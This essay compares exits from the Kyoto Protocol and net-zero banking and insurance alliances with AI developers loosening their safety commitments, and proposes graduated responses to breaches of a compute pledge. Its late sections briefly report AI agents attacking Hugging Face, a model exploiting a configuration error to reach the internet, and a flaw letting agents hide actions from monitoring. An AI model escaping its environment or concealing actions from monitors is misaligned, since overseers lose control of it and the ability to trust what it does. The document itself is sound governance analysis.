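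Few countries followed the United States, then the largest emitter, in refusing to ratify. The European Union, Japan, Canada and New Zealand all ratified in 2002, Russia followed in November 2004, and the treaty took effect on 16 February 2005. Australia was the only sizeable industrialised country that also refused. Its government said in 2002 that ratifying was not in the national interest while the United States and developing countries had no obligations, but a new government ratified in December 2007.

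Kyoto's entry condition probably helped. A country that ratified in 2002 had no obligations until enough others had joined, so it did not risk limiting its emissions alone. A safety pledge could start the same way, although the last company needed could demand concessions, as Russia did.

### Article 27 and the 30 per cent penalty

Article 27 of the Kyoto Protocol lets a party withdraw by written notice once three years have passed since the treaty took effect for it. The withdrawal takes effect a year after the United Nations receives the notice, or later if the party prefers. The party does not have to give a reason or make a payment, and the article does not address the obligations of those who remain. The 55 per cent condition applied only to the treaty's start, so the treaty did not need a minimum level of participation to stay in force.

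A country that stayed in the Kyoto Protocol but missed its target had to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus 30 per cent. If it was allowed 100 units and emitted 110, its next allowance would fall by 13 units, the 10 it owed plus a penalty of 3. Climate Action Network (2021), a coalition of campaign groups, explains that the country also had to submit a plan for returning to compliance and could not sell any of its allowance to other countries in the meantime.

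These penalties were weaker than they looked. The size of the next allowance was still negotiable, and under Article 21 no country could receive a new target without its written consent. A country that owed 13 units could hold out for an allowance 13 units larger to offset the deduction. If it accepted no new target, it had no allowance to deduct from. The ban on selling units would not hurt a country that had missed its target either, since such a country needed to buy them.

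The penalty's legal force was also doubtful. Article 18 requires a treaty amendment for any compliance procedure with binding consequences. Saudi Arabia proposed one, but the parties never agreed on it and instead adopted the procedure by an ordinary decision in 2005. The draft of that decision, the UNFCCC's *Procedures and mechanisms relating to compliance under the Kyoto Protocol* (2005), had a ten-member "enforcement branch" judge breaches. A country that used the full time allowed for each submission and hearing could delay a final ruling for about 35 weeks. The process could not begin until experts had reviewed emissions for all five years, which took until 2015.

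Climate Action Network noted that the Umbrella Group, a negotiating bloc of industrialised countries outside the European Union, had fought hard at Marrakesh for rules on how a suspended party could regain its trading rights. It inferred that these countries expected to be fully bound. But Canada, Japan, Russia and New Zealand belonged to the bloc and none took a target for the second commitment period, so hard bargaining over penalties turned out to be poor evidence that a country meant to stay.

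### Russia and Japan decline a second target

Kyoto's first targets expired at the end of 2012, and a country that did not want new ones could decline them. Russia had kept this option open from the start, saying in its 2004 statement that it would decide about later periods after seeing how the negotiations went.

In December 2010, during talks in Cancún, Russia and Japan stated in writing that they would not accept new commitments under the Kyoto Protocol. The UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties* (2013) dates Russia's letter to 8 December and Japan's to 10 December. Canada also refused new commitments that year, according to Dawn's *Canada withdraws from Kyoto Protocol* (2011). New Zealand remained a party to Kyoto but announced in November 2012 that it would set a target under the broader 1992 climate convention, where targets were not legally binding.

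None of these decisions broke the treaty or required a year's notice. But the parties agreed that from January 2013, only countries with a second target could trade allowances valid for the new period or acquire credits from emission-cutting projects in developing countries. This was a loss for Russia, at least on paper. Its emissions had collapsed along with Soviet industry and were still about a third below their 1990 level, so it could have accepted a fairly undemanding target and had allowances left to sell. Its refusal is therefore hard to explain by the cost of complying.

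A fixed term creates a date on which every party can leave without breaking its word. An AI pledge that lasted a year and then needed renewal would have the same weakness, even if its withdrawal clause were strict. But some companies might refuse to sign anything longer.

### Canada's withdrawal

Canada's target was 6 per cent below its 1990 emissions, or about 558 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year. It emitted about 700 million tonnes a year in 2008–2012, and its 2012 emissions were roughly 18 per cent above the 1990 level. Over the five years, it exceeded its target by about 700 million tonnes. The extra 30 per cent would have brought the penalty to about 910 million tonnes, more than a year and a half of Canada's allowance.

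Canada's environment minister, Peter Kent, announced the withdrawal on 12 December 2011, just after returning from climate talks in Durban, where delegates had agreed to extend Kyoto. *Canada out of Kyoto*, in Maclean's, printed his statement in full. He argued that a treaty without limits on the United States and China could not work, and that an earlier Liberal government had signed with no intention of meeting its target. He said that to comply by 2012, Canada would have to either take every vehicle off the road or close its farms and cut off the heating in every building. The only alternative, he said, was to send $14 billion abroad, or $1,600 per family, with no benefit to the climate.

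The $14 billion was an estimate of the cost of complying with Kyoto. Curry and McCarthy (2011), in *Canada formally abandons Kyoto Protocol climate change*, reported Kent as saying that Canada would have to spend the money on carbon credits from other countries. China Daily (2011) and Maclean's both called it a penalty, but Kyoto had no fines. The estimate works out at $20 a tonne for a shortfall of 700 million tonnes. Credits from projects in developing countries were trading at around €5 that month, so the actual cost might have been much smaller, although a purchase on that scale would have pushed up the price.

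Canada could also have stayed in the treaty, missed its target and paid nothing. The penalty was a deduction from a country's emissions allowance for the next period, and it would have had no effect because Canada had already refused a second target. By leaving, Canada avoided a formal finding of non-compliance and a long argument about what it owed.

The government hurried because, as China Daily reported, Canada had to give notice by the end of 2011 to avoid being bound. A notice in January 2012 would have taken effect in January 2013, after the five-year period had ended. The United Nations (2011) recorded Canada's notice on 15 December 2011, with effect from 15 December 2012, which was 16 days before the period ended and years before anyone would have added up Canada's emissions. Drafters of an AI safety pledge could prevent this by keeping a departing party liable for what it did as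 a member. Without such a rule, a company could exceed a yearly limit on computing power from January and leave the pledge in December, before the auditors reported.

Canada had in practice abandoned its target long before it withdrew. Kent said the withdrawal formalised the government's position since 2006 that it would not implement the treaty. Canada, a prominent member, openly failed to keep its promise for about five years, and no other party left because of it.

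### The countries that stayed

Kent said that Kyoto covered less than 30 per cent of world emissions before the Durban talks and less than 13 per cent after them. He was a critic of the treaty, but other estimates for the second period were similar, at around 14 or 15 per cent. He put the share of Canada, the only country to formally withdraw, at 2 per cent, so most of the fall came from Japan and Russia, which let their targets expire.

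Every country that had a target and stayed in the protocol for the whole first period met its target, though some had to buy allowances or credits. In Doha in December 2012, 37 countries and the European Union accepted targets for 2013–2020. The EU's target was 20 per cent below 1990 emissions, Norway's was 16 per cent and Australia's was 0.5 per cent.

The EU had to do little extra to keep this promise. According to a document published by EU Monitor, the emission levels came from EU laws already in force for 2013–2020. The EU's emissions were also nearly a fifth below the 1990 level by 2012, so it had almost reached the new target before the period began. Even if every other country had left Kyoto, European power stations and factories would still have faced the same domestic limits.

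According to the UNFCCC, the Doha targets needed acceptance by 144 parties and did not become binding until 31 December 2020, the last day of the eight years they covered. Until then, countries applied them provisionally or through their own laws. This is strong evidence that something other than the treaty's legal force kept the remaining members complying.

The exits may still have made those members less ambitious. The EU had offered to cut emissions by 30 per cent instead of 20 if other developed countries made comparable efforts and developing countries contributed adequately. It kept the unconditional 20 per cent target but never moved to 30. Norway, Switzerland and Liechtenstein attached similar conditions to larger cuts. Each of these governments had in effect made two pledges, and another country's exit could release it only from the larger one.

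An agreement can remain legally in force after members withdraw but lose most of its effect. The Kyoto Protocol still exists as a treaty, but it no longer limits anyone's emissions because no further round of targets followed after 2020.

### Whether Kyoto's exits caused one another

It is hard to find a point at which Russia, Japan or Canada changed its position because another had left. Russia's and Japan's letters were two days apart, and Canada withdrew a year later, but Russia had reserved its decision in 2004, Canada had given up on its target in 2006, and Japan had announced its refusal at the opening of the Cancún talks, before Russia's letter.

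All three objected to a treaty that placed no limits on the two largest emitters, the United States and China. Each could have decided to leave for that reason alone, without considering the other two. In that sense, the American refusal probably contributed directly to the later exits, though about ten years passed before they happened.

Japan, Canada and Russia had all ratified knowing that neither the United States nor China had a limit. One likely reason for the delay is that China's emissions more than doubled between 2001 and 2010, which greatly widened the gap in the treaty's coverage. Another likely reason is that governments had to decide about new targets in 2010, and they could refuse these with a letter instead of an embarrassing withdrawal. A similar gap could open in an AI pledge if a developer that had never signed began to catch up with the signatories.

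Canada's withdrawal had no visible followers, and the UN register still lists no other withdrawal. DW's *Quitting Kyoto* (2011) reported that China criticised the decision, even though one of Canada's main complaints was that the protocol did not limit China's emissions.

Withdrawals from the Paris Agreement, which replaced Kyoto as the main climate treaty, have followed a similar pattern. The United States left on 4 November 2020, rejoined in February 2021 and left again on 27 January 2026. No other country left in 2020, and none had followed by the time the second withdrawal took effect. Argentina called its negotiators home from the UN climate conference in November 2024 but stayed in the agreement. The fact that other countries stayed is only weak evidence of their commitment. Countries choose their own targets and face no penalty for missing them, so a government that loses interest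 has little to gain by leaving.

### Ten months in the banking alliance

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance began in April 2021 with 43 banks, under the finance programme of the UN Environment Programme. At its peak it had nearly 150 members, according to AFP's *UN-backed climate banking alliance ceases operations* (2025). They held more than 40 per cent of global banking assets, according to Mexico Business News' *UN-Backed Net-Zero Banking Alliance Shuts Down* (2025).

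A bank joined the Net-Zero Banking Alliance when its chief executive signed the commitment. It then had 18 months to set its first targets for the emissions of the companies and projects it financed. According to the Washington Examiner's *International climate banking alliance calls it quits after defections*, members had to align their financing with the aim of limiting global warming to 1.5°C. Each bank chose its own targets and could leave at any time without penalty.

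| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 December 2024 | Goldman Sachs leaves |
| 20 December | Wells Fargo leaves |
| 31 December | Citigroup and Bank of America leave |
| 2 January 2025 | Morgan Stanley leaves |
| 7 January | JPMorgan Chase leaves |
| 17–31 January | Canada's six largest banks leave, four of them on the 17th |
| February | Macquarie of Australia leaves |
| March | Sumitomo Mitsui, Nomura, MUFG and Mizuho of Japan leave |
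| April | The remaining members loosen the rules |
| 11 July | HSBC leaves |
| August | Barclays and UBS leave |
| 27 August | The alliance pauses its work and starts a vote on its future |
| 3 October | The alliance closes |

The twenty banks in this list were a small minority of the members, and well over a hundred remained when the alliance closed. But the six American banks alone had about $14 trillion in assets, and the list includes most of the members with a large worldwide business. The losses were much larger if banks are weighted by size, as Granovetter's example weights friends and strangers differently, than if they are simply counted.

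In April 2025 the alliance's remaining members voted to drop the strict 1.5°C requirement. Banks could instead aim for "well below" 2°C, the Paris Agreement's weaker goal, and Argus Media's *Members vote to wrap up net zero banking initiative* (2025) described the new guidance as more flexible. HSBC, Barclays and UBS left anyway, which suggests that the strictness of the rules was not the main problem.

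The alliance's steering group proposed in August to replace membership with a set of published guidelines. UNEP FI (2025), the UN finance programme, presented this as the best way to keep supporting banks worldwide. When the members agreed, the alliance ceased operations "immediately", a spokesperson told Insurance Journal (2025), though its guidance on setting targets remains available. The members chose to close the alliance even though no rule required it and they could have continued as a smaller group.

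### Political pressure and contagion among the banks

Most of the departing banks revealed little about why they left, saying only that they remained committed to their climate goals and could pursue them independently. HSBC added that the alliance had been useful when banks were first working out how to set targets. Such assurances did not always last. Wells Fargo dropped its goal of net-zero financed emissions by 2050 in February 2025, about ten weeks after leaving the alliance.

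Legal and political pressure from Republicans gave the American banks a strong shared reason to leave. Republican state attorneys general had been investigating all six over their membership since October 2022. In June 2024 Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee published a report accusing financial firms of forming a "climate cartel". Donald Trump won the presidential election on 5 November, and three weeks later Texas and ten other states sued three large asset managers, alleging that they had conspired to reduce coal production. Goldman Sachs left the banking alliance nine days later. After several of the banks had left, the Texas attorney general closed reviews that could have led them to lose business with the state.

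Six rivals left within 33 days, and a common threat explains this better than imitation alone. The threat also helps explain the exits abroad, since the Canadian, Japanese and British banks that left had substantial business in the United States. Euro-area supervisors require BNP Paribas and ING to manage climate risks, and both banks were still members when the vote began.

But the threat does not fully explain the exits, because the six American banks had put up with investigations for two years without leaving. The election made the threat more serious, but each exit may also have made the next one easier. A bank that leaves after its main competitors attracts less criticism from environmental groups, and a bank that stays after the others have gone becomes a more obvious target for hostile politicians. The four Canadian banks that announced their exits on the same day avoided being first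 or last.

Barclays provided the clearest evidence of contagion. It said in August 2025 that, with most of the global banks gone, the alliance no longer had the membership to support the bank's transition. This explanation closely matches the idea of a staying threshold. Barclays may have had another motive and found this reason convenient, but it could have given the same vague explanation as the other banks, and an alliance without the biggest lenders was plausibly less useful for setting common standards.

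Most likely, political pressure started the exits and contagion led to more of them than pressure alone would have, especially after January. It is impossible to say how many of the later departures each caused. ESG Dive (2025) reported the same general pattern, with exits beginning in the United States and then reaching Canada.

The Net Zero Asset Managers initiative, a related group, carried on after Vanguard, the world's second-largest asset manager, left in December 2022. It suspended its activities within days of the departure of BlackRock, the largest, on 9 January 2025. BlackRock is bigger than Vanguard, but the political situation had also changed a great deal. A leading member's exit seems to do the most damage when the remaining members are already under pressure.

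### The Net-Zero Insurance Alliance

An alliance of insurers had broken up in much the same way two years earlier. Eight European insurers and reinsurers founded the Net-Zero Insurance Alliance in July 2021, and it grew to about 30 members. Munich Re left on 31 March 2023, saying that insurers could not pursue climate goals collectively on a global scale without serious antitrust risk. Zurich left five days later, and Hannover Re in mid-April.

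On 15 May, 23 American state attorneys general wrote to the members about possible violations of antitrust law and demanded documents. Swiss Re, Allianz, SCOR, AXA and several other members left before the end of the month. An AXA executive had chaired the alliance, and six of its eight founders had now left. In July the alliance stopped requiring its members to set targets, and in April 2024 the UN programme replaced it with a discussion forum.

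Three insurers had already left when the attorneys general sent their letter, so the attorneys general did not start the exits. But the letter went to every member at once, which gave each insurer good reason to expect more exits even if it thought the legal case was weak, and the exits sped up as a result.

Antitrust risk is unusual because it depends partly on the agreement itself. An insurer could lower its risk by leaving and adopting identical targets by itself, since an independent decision is not a conspiracy. Munich Re said it would keep its climate goals. Similarly, an AI developer could leave a pledge but keep the same training limit. The remaining signatories could not easily tell this from a real abandonment, and under automatic release they would all be released anyway. Developers already face lawsuits over pacing, so an exit could realistically begin this way.

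### Why Kyoto lasted longer

Legal form made some difference to how quickly members left. Canada had to give a year's notice, and governments that had ratified the Kyoto Protocol often had national laws to carry it out. A bank could leave the alliance with a short announcement, and a new chief executive could reverse a predecessor's signature without asking a legislature. Canada withdrew from Kyoto more than ten years after the United States rejected it, while JPMorgan Chase left the banking alliance 32 days after Goldman Sachs.

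Formal penalties probably mattered much less, since the alliance had none and Kyoto's were easy to avoid. The two agreements differed more in the outside pressure on members that stayed. No powerful outsider punished Germany or Norway for remaining in Kyoto, whereas American officials threatened banks and insurers with investigations, lawsuits and lost business. The alliance's own penalties would have had to be severe to outweigh those threats, and few banks would have joined a voluntary alliance with such penalties.

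The remaining members of the two agreements also had different reasons to comply. European governments had already written their Kyoto targets into law and would have cut emissions regardless of what Canada did. Membership of the banking alliance offered guidance and helped a bank's reputation, but banks could use the guidance without being members once it was published, and the alliance's reputation declined as the best-known banks left. Each bank's remaining reasons to comply were its own view of climate risk and its national regulator's requirements, which could be extensive in the euro area and very limited in the United States.

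Competition between the members was probably not decisive in either case. A bank that refuses to finance a coal mine can lose the business to a rival, and Canada worried about competing with American industry, but neither faced the prospect of a single defector gaining a permanent lead, as frontier developers do. Developers that signed a training cap might face legal trouble similar to the banks', could leave as easily, and would have a stronger competitive reason to follow the first company out. A law that imposed the same cap on every developer in its jurisdiction would give each a reason to comply whatever the others did, as European law did under Kyoto, though it would not restrain developers elsewhere.

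## Whether AI developers' commitments have already unravelled

AI developers have never had a reciprocal pledge that could collapse as the banking alliance did. But several have published policies on what they will do if their models become dangerous, and by mid-2026 four of the largest companies had weakened theirs. The dates and stated reasons suggest that the companies were mostly responding to the same pressures rather than to each other. If each had weakened its policy because another had, this would be an exit cascade, even without any formal release.

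### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Eleven other companies later adopted similar policies, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic built its policy around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards that become stricter as models become more capable. ASL-3, for example, includes filters that block requests for help with chemical or biological weapons, and stronger protection against model theft.

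Anthropic had to pause training if a model was about to reach a new level before the safeguards were ready. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which said the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

Anthropic's promise was unilateral, but it had an escape clause. In 2023 the clause covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. Anthropic broadened the clause in the second version of the policy, saying it might lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent ones. In that case, it would also press the American government to regulate. Williams and Freund concluded that all of Anthropic's commitments had therefore been conditional in principle.

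Few people seem to have read it that way. Holden Karnofsky, who led the 2026 rewrite, accepted in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. One reader replied under the post that Anthropic employees had called the policy binding more than a dozen times.

### The policy of February 2026

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals' actions from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The company plans to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 against chemical and biological weapons. Security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing a model is now only a recommendation for the industry.

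Anthropic also raised the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Previously, once a model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, Anthropic had to make a case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The new threshold is a model that could compress two years of progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one year, and even then the "strong argument" for safety is only a recommendation.

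Anthropic did not weaken any existing safeguard. It must now publish a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, as well as a list of safety goals against which it grades itself. Williams and Freund at first disliked the new policy but came to see it more favourably, because they thought it better to admit a constraint than to leave in place a promise the company would not honour.

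An appendix contains three promises that depend on competitors. The first two concern "highly capable" models, which could automate or greatly accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as weapons development or AI itself:

- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has "a significant lead".
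- If Anthropic has strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or close to having them, can make that argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.
- If a competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but will not necessarily delay anything.

Suppose Anthropic and two rivals are all close to building such a model, and only one of the rivals has strong safeguards. Neither of Anthropic's promises to delay applies, because it has no significant lead and not all its competitors have strong safeguards. One competitor without them is enough to free Anthropic from delaying, just as one exit would be under a unanimous pledge. A delay would also hurt Anthropic most in this situation.

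Under the old policy, Anthropic started with strict safeguards and could relax them if rivals fell short. Not knowing what a rival was doing was a reason to keep them. The new policy starts with looser requirements, which Anthropic tightens if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead, so the looser requirements stay in place when it doesn't know what a rival is doing. Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, kept the appendix on competitors.

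### Anthropic's reasons

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told Time magazine that it did not make sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted by Semafor. The policy likewise argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

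Anthropic added that this situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for. It therefore dropped its promise because of what it expected rivals to do, before the promise had required it to pause.

Anthropic's announcement (2026) gave three further reasons. Its tests could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade anyone else to act. Governments had come to care more about competitiveness than safety. And one company might be unable to provide some of the safeguards that later levels would need. The research organisation RAND had concluded that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

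Williams and Freund also note that Anthropic's old policy gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could mean expensive safeguards or a pause. Signatories to a reciprocal pledge would have the same incentive if they assessed their own models.

### The July 2026 index

Seven reviewers assessed nine AI companies on 37 indicators for the *AI Safety Index* (July 2026), published by the non-profit Future of Life Institute. They found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory) and Meta had "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally as their models approached danger thresholds. Some of the four cited conditions that depended on competitors. Anthropic still received the highest overall grade, a C+.

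The institute is not neutral. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* noted that it has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. The French developer Mistral, which received a failing grade, objected that the method penalises companies that publish their models for others to adapt. These concerns affect the grades more than the finding about pauses, which anyone can check by comparing successive versions of a company's policy. Anthropic's own documents confirm the part of that finding that concerns Anthropic.

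The index's summary presents the four retreats as one trend without dating each of them. The institute urged Anthropic and Google DeepMind to reverse their retreats on pausing, but its main recommendations for OpenAI and Meta concern other matters. The institute stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, the day before Anthropic offered to slow down if others did.

### Contagion or common pressure among the developers

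The main changes with known dates begin with Anthropic's broader escape clause of 2024:

| Date | Company | Change | Did it refer to rivals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 October 2024 | Anthropic | Broadens the clause that lets it lower its safeguards | Yes |
| 31 March 2025 | Anthropic | Drops its promise to have tests for the next safety level ready by the time it builds models at the current one | No |
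| April 2025 | OpenAI | Allows itself to relax safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable ones | Yes |
| 14 May 2025 | Anthropic | Stops requiring ASL-3 security to protect against sophisticated insiders | No |
| 24 February 2026 | Anthropic | Drops its promise to pause | Yes |

None of these changes formally released any other developer from its commitments, but each could have made the next one easier. OpenAI added its clause six months after Anthropic added a similar one, and Anthropic gave up its promise to pause ten months after OpenAI's change. These gaps are long compared with the few weeks in which the American banks left their alliance, and the order of events cannot show that one caused another.

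When Anthropic dropped its promise, it complained that competitors might race ahead. Canada had made a similar complaint about the United States and China when it left the Kyoto Protocol. Anthropic's change therefore fits the idea of a staying threshold. It does not look like part of a cascade, because Anthropic did not point to any rival that had weakened a promise, and even credited OpenAI and Google DeepMind with adopting policies similar to its own.

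In 2025 Anthropic explained its changes without mentioning competitors. It called the promise about tests an unnecessary complication and said the dangers ASL-3 was meant to address did not require protection against sophisticated insiders. Critics were not persuaded, and *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* noted that later in May Claude Opus 4 became the first model to trigger the ASL-3 protections. The company had therefore loosened the requirement just before it first applied.

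A company that writes, interprets and amends its own policy can loosen it without waiting for a rival to leave. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compared six ways of governing AI and rated developers' voluntary commitments as the weakest in institutional design. Because of that weakness, several companies could have retreated without one prompting another, especially if they faced similar commercial pressure. Semafor reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation.

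Contagion is more plausible after February 2026 than before it. Williams and Freund worried that companies that modelled their policies on Anthropic's would use its change as an excuse to weaken their own. Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, described outsiders asking why anybody else should make a commitment that Anthropic could not. The clearest evidence would be a company that dropped its promise soon afterwards and cited Anthropic, as Barclays cited the departure of other banks. The institute's summary includes no such case.

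OpenAI said in August that it was rewriting its own policy, the Preparedness Framework. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* explained that most of the text dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical. OpenAI was slowing some of its work for safety reasons when it announced the rewrite, so it is hard to describe the change as following Anthropic in abandoning commitments.

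### OpenAI's pauses

The companies had several excuses to abandon restraint in the second half of 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic each held back some work while competitors carried on.

OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) also described a new rule requiring staff to pause a training run or test immediately if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a safety alert is false. OpenAI wrote that meeting its higher security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Anthropic did not match the pause. Four days before OpenAI announced the pause, Anthropic had said that its own most capable models would not need one if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report.

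OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. This pause covered training and internal use of its most capable models and lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, fixed the flaws the agents found and resumed on 1 October. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, during the pause.

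OpenAI gave security reasons for both pausing and resuming. Pressure from rivals may have made it hurry, but it did not claim that their failure to pause entitled it to resume.

### Anthropic's delay and Google's releases

Anthropic was due to begin pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model in November. It postponed the start until January, a delay of at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model better against theft and to improve its alignment (how reliably it acts as its developers intend). Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reported that the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

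Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) counted four Gemini 4 releases by Google between mid-October and 18 November. Google claimed that the last of these models topped a ranking of coding agents. Google had not promised to wait, so these releases were not a defection. Anthropic, which had told investors about its delay on 26 October, still kept to its plan through the releases that followed. In the threshold model's terms, it behaved as if its staying threshold for a six-week delay were zero.

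A longer delay could have a different result. Amodei wrote that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so a company can hope to catch up after waiting six weeks but may not after waiting a year. Anthropic also limited what it gave up. It put the general release of some newer models on hold until it could detect misuse better, but it had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

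The delay was also small compared with the company's pace of progress. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If that progress stopped for six weeks, the other 46 weeks of the year would still bring about as much progress as 92 weeks at the earlier pace.

Anthropic has accepted, on its own, a 14-day wait before it uses a new model to help build later ones. Amodei wants the law to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days, more than four times as long. The difference gives a rough idea of how much rivals matter. It may partly reflect that Anthropic calls its own rule an experiment, but the company would also lose less from a long wait if its competitors had to wait too.

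Amodei made one promise that did not depend on competitors. He believes AI can be built safely, and wrote that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". He did not say what evidence would change his mind. A commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) thought it was rational for Anthropic to want every developer to slow down but not to stop alone unless it thinks disaster is inevitable.

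Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day Amodei's essay appeared, but the rise does not show that investors welcomed the delay. Tech Trenches pointed out that the shares were joining major indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy them.

### What outsiders can verify

Outsiders can see when a company releases a model, but not whether it has postponed a training run. Tech Trenches objected that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or would see when pretraining began. It still believed that the company had moved something, because a false statement in a share prospectus carries legal risk. METR could not confirm the delay because its stay at Anthropic ended before the postponed run was due to start.

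Even a real postponement might have required little sacrifice. Another commenter under StanislavKrym's post suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the next weeks refining them anyway. Someone else replied that an employee would probably expose a fake delay. To rule out the possibility that the delay fit Anthropic's existing plans, an evaluator would need the original schedule and records of how the company used its computing power during the wait.

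OpenAI's account of its September pause also rests mainly on its own statements. The safety research groups METR and Redwood Research reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in 2026 and found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the two groups had not verified the fixes.

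Google's four releases were public within weeks, while Anthropic's delay gave rivals nothing to observe. Under a reciprocal pledge, a signatory that judged the others by what it could see would overestimate how many had abandoned the pledge, and might abandon it too.

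## Graduated responses to a breach

Auditors will sometimes mistakenly find an honest company in breach. If the only response to a breach is to release everyone from the pledge, one such mistake can end the agreement. The signatories can reduce this danger by starting with a mild response and moving to harsher ones only if the evidence gets stronger or the breach continues.

### How often false findings would end a pledge

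Suppose a pledge has six signatories, and each has a 2 per cent chance per quarter of facing a false finding. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one in a quarter is

1 − 0.98⁶ ≈ 11.4 per cent

Even if all six companies always complied, a pledge that ends at the first finding of a breach would last about nine quarters on average (1/0.114), though it would probably end within 18 months.

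If breaches are rare, most findings of a breach will be wrong. Suppose each company breaks the limit in 1 per cent of quarters, and the auditors catch 80 per cent of breaches but also report a breach in 2 per cent of the quarters without one. In 10,000 quarterly audits, they would catch 80 of the 100 breaches and make 198 false findings, so only 29 per cent of their findings would be right. If a second, independent team with the same error rates checked each finding, it would confirm 64 of the real breaches and about four of the false findings, so 94 per cent of the confirmed findings would be right.

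The second team may not be independent, though, because both teams could misread the same ambiguous records. If it repeated half of the first team's mistakes, a pledge that ended at the first confirmed finding would last about 17 quarters on average even with full compliance, compared with more than 400 if the teams were fully independent. A second check is therefore worth having before any drastic step, but the early responses should also do little harm if the finding is wrong.

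### Six responses, from a private query to release

The table shows one possible series of escalating responses for a pledge that caps each company's computing power. It assumes that auditors establish the facts and an independent panel rules on them. The time limits are illustrative.

| Response | Evidence required | Who may act | How long it lasts | How the company returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
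| Private query | Reasonable doubt, such as an unexplained rise in electricity use | Any signatory, through the auditors | Up to 14 days | It shows the auditors its records |
| Formal finding | An audit report showing that a breach is more likely than not | The panel | Until the company corrects the breach | It makes up the excess and the auditors confirm this |
| Publication | A finding that the company has left uncorrected for 30 days | The panel | Until the company corrects the breach | The panel publishes the correction |
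| Loss of shared benefits | A breach still uncorrected after 60 days, or a second finding within a year | The panel | One quarter, renewable | It passes the next quarterly audit |
| Matched relaxation | Confirmation by a second audit team that a material breach gave the company an advantage | Each other signatory, up to a ceiling set by the panel | One quarter, renewable | It gives up as much computing power as it overused |
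| Release | Confirmation by a second audit team that a material breach was deliberate or is continuing | Each other signatory, for itself | Until the released company chooses to resume | Every remaining signatory agrees to readmit it |

Suppose the cap is 100 units of computing power per quarter, and company D's electricity consumption suggests that it used 120 units for training. If D can show the auditors that the extra power went to serving customers, the matter ends there and its rivals learn nothing about its business. If D did use 120 units for training, the panel finds a breach and D may use no more than 80 the next quarter. The harsher responses apply only if D refuses to accept this reduction or exceeds the cap again.

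The shared benefits could include joint research funds, common testing tools and a vote on future limits. The other companies should still warn D about dangerous faults they find, because withholding a warning would make an accident more likely.

Matched relaxation also needs a limit. If the other five companies each used 20 extra units in response to D's 20, the total excess would rise to 120. Dividing 20 units among the five would partly compensate them and add much less risk.

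The panel also needs the power to skip steps. A private query makes little sense if a company has openly trained a model with ten times the computing power it was allowed.

### Forgiveness when players make mistakes

The best-known alternative to permanent retaliation is *tit for tat*, in which a player starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move. It works well if both players can see each other's moves accurately, but a single misreading can start a cycle of retaliation. If developer A wrongly concludes that B raced, A races in the next round. In the round after that, B copies A and races, while A copies B's restraint. They take turns racing until one of them makes another mistake.

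With the payoffs used earlier (5 for racing alone, 3 for joint restraint, 1 for a joint race and 0 for holding back alone), each developer averages 2.5 per round during the feud. A second mistake may end the feud or lead both developers to race. If misreadings are equally likely in either direction, the four combinations of moves become equally common in the long run and the average payoff falls to 2.25, however rare the mistakes are.

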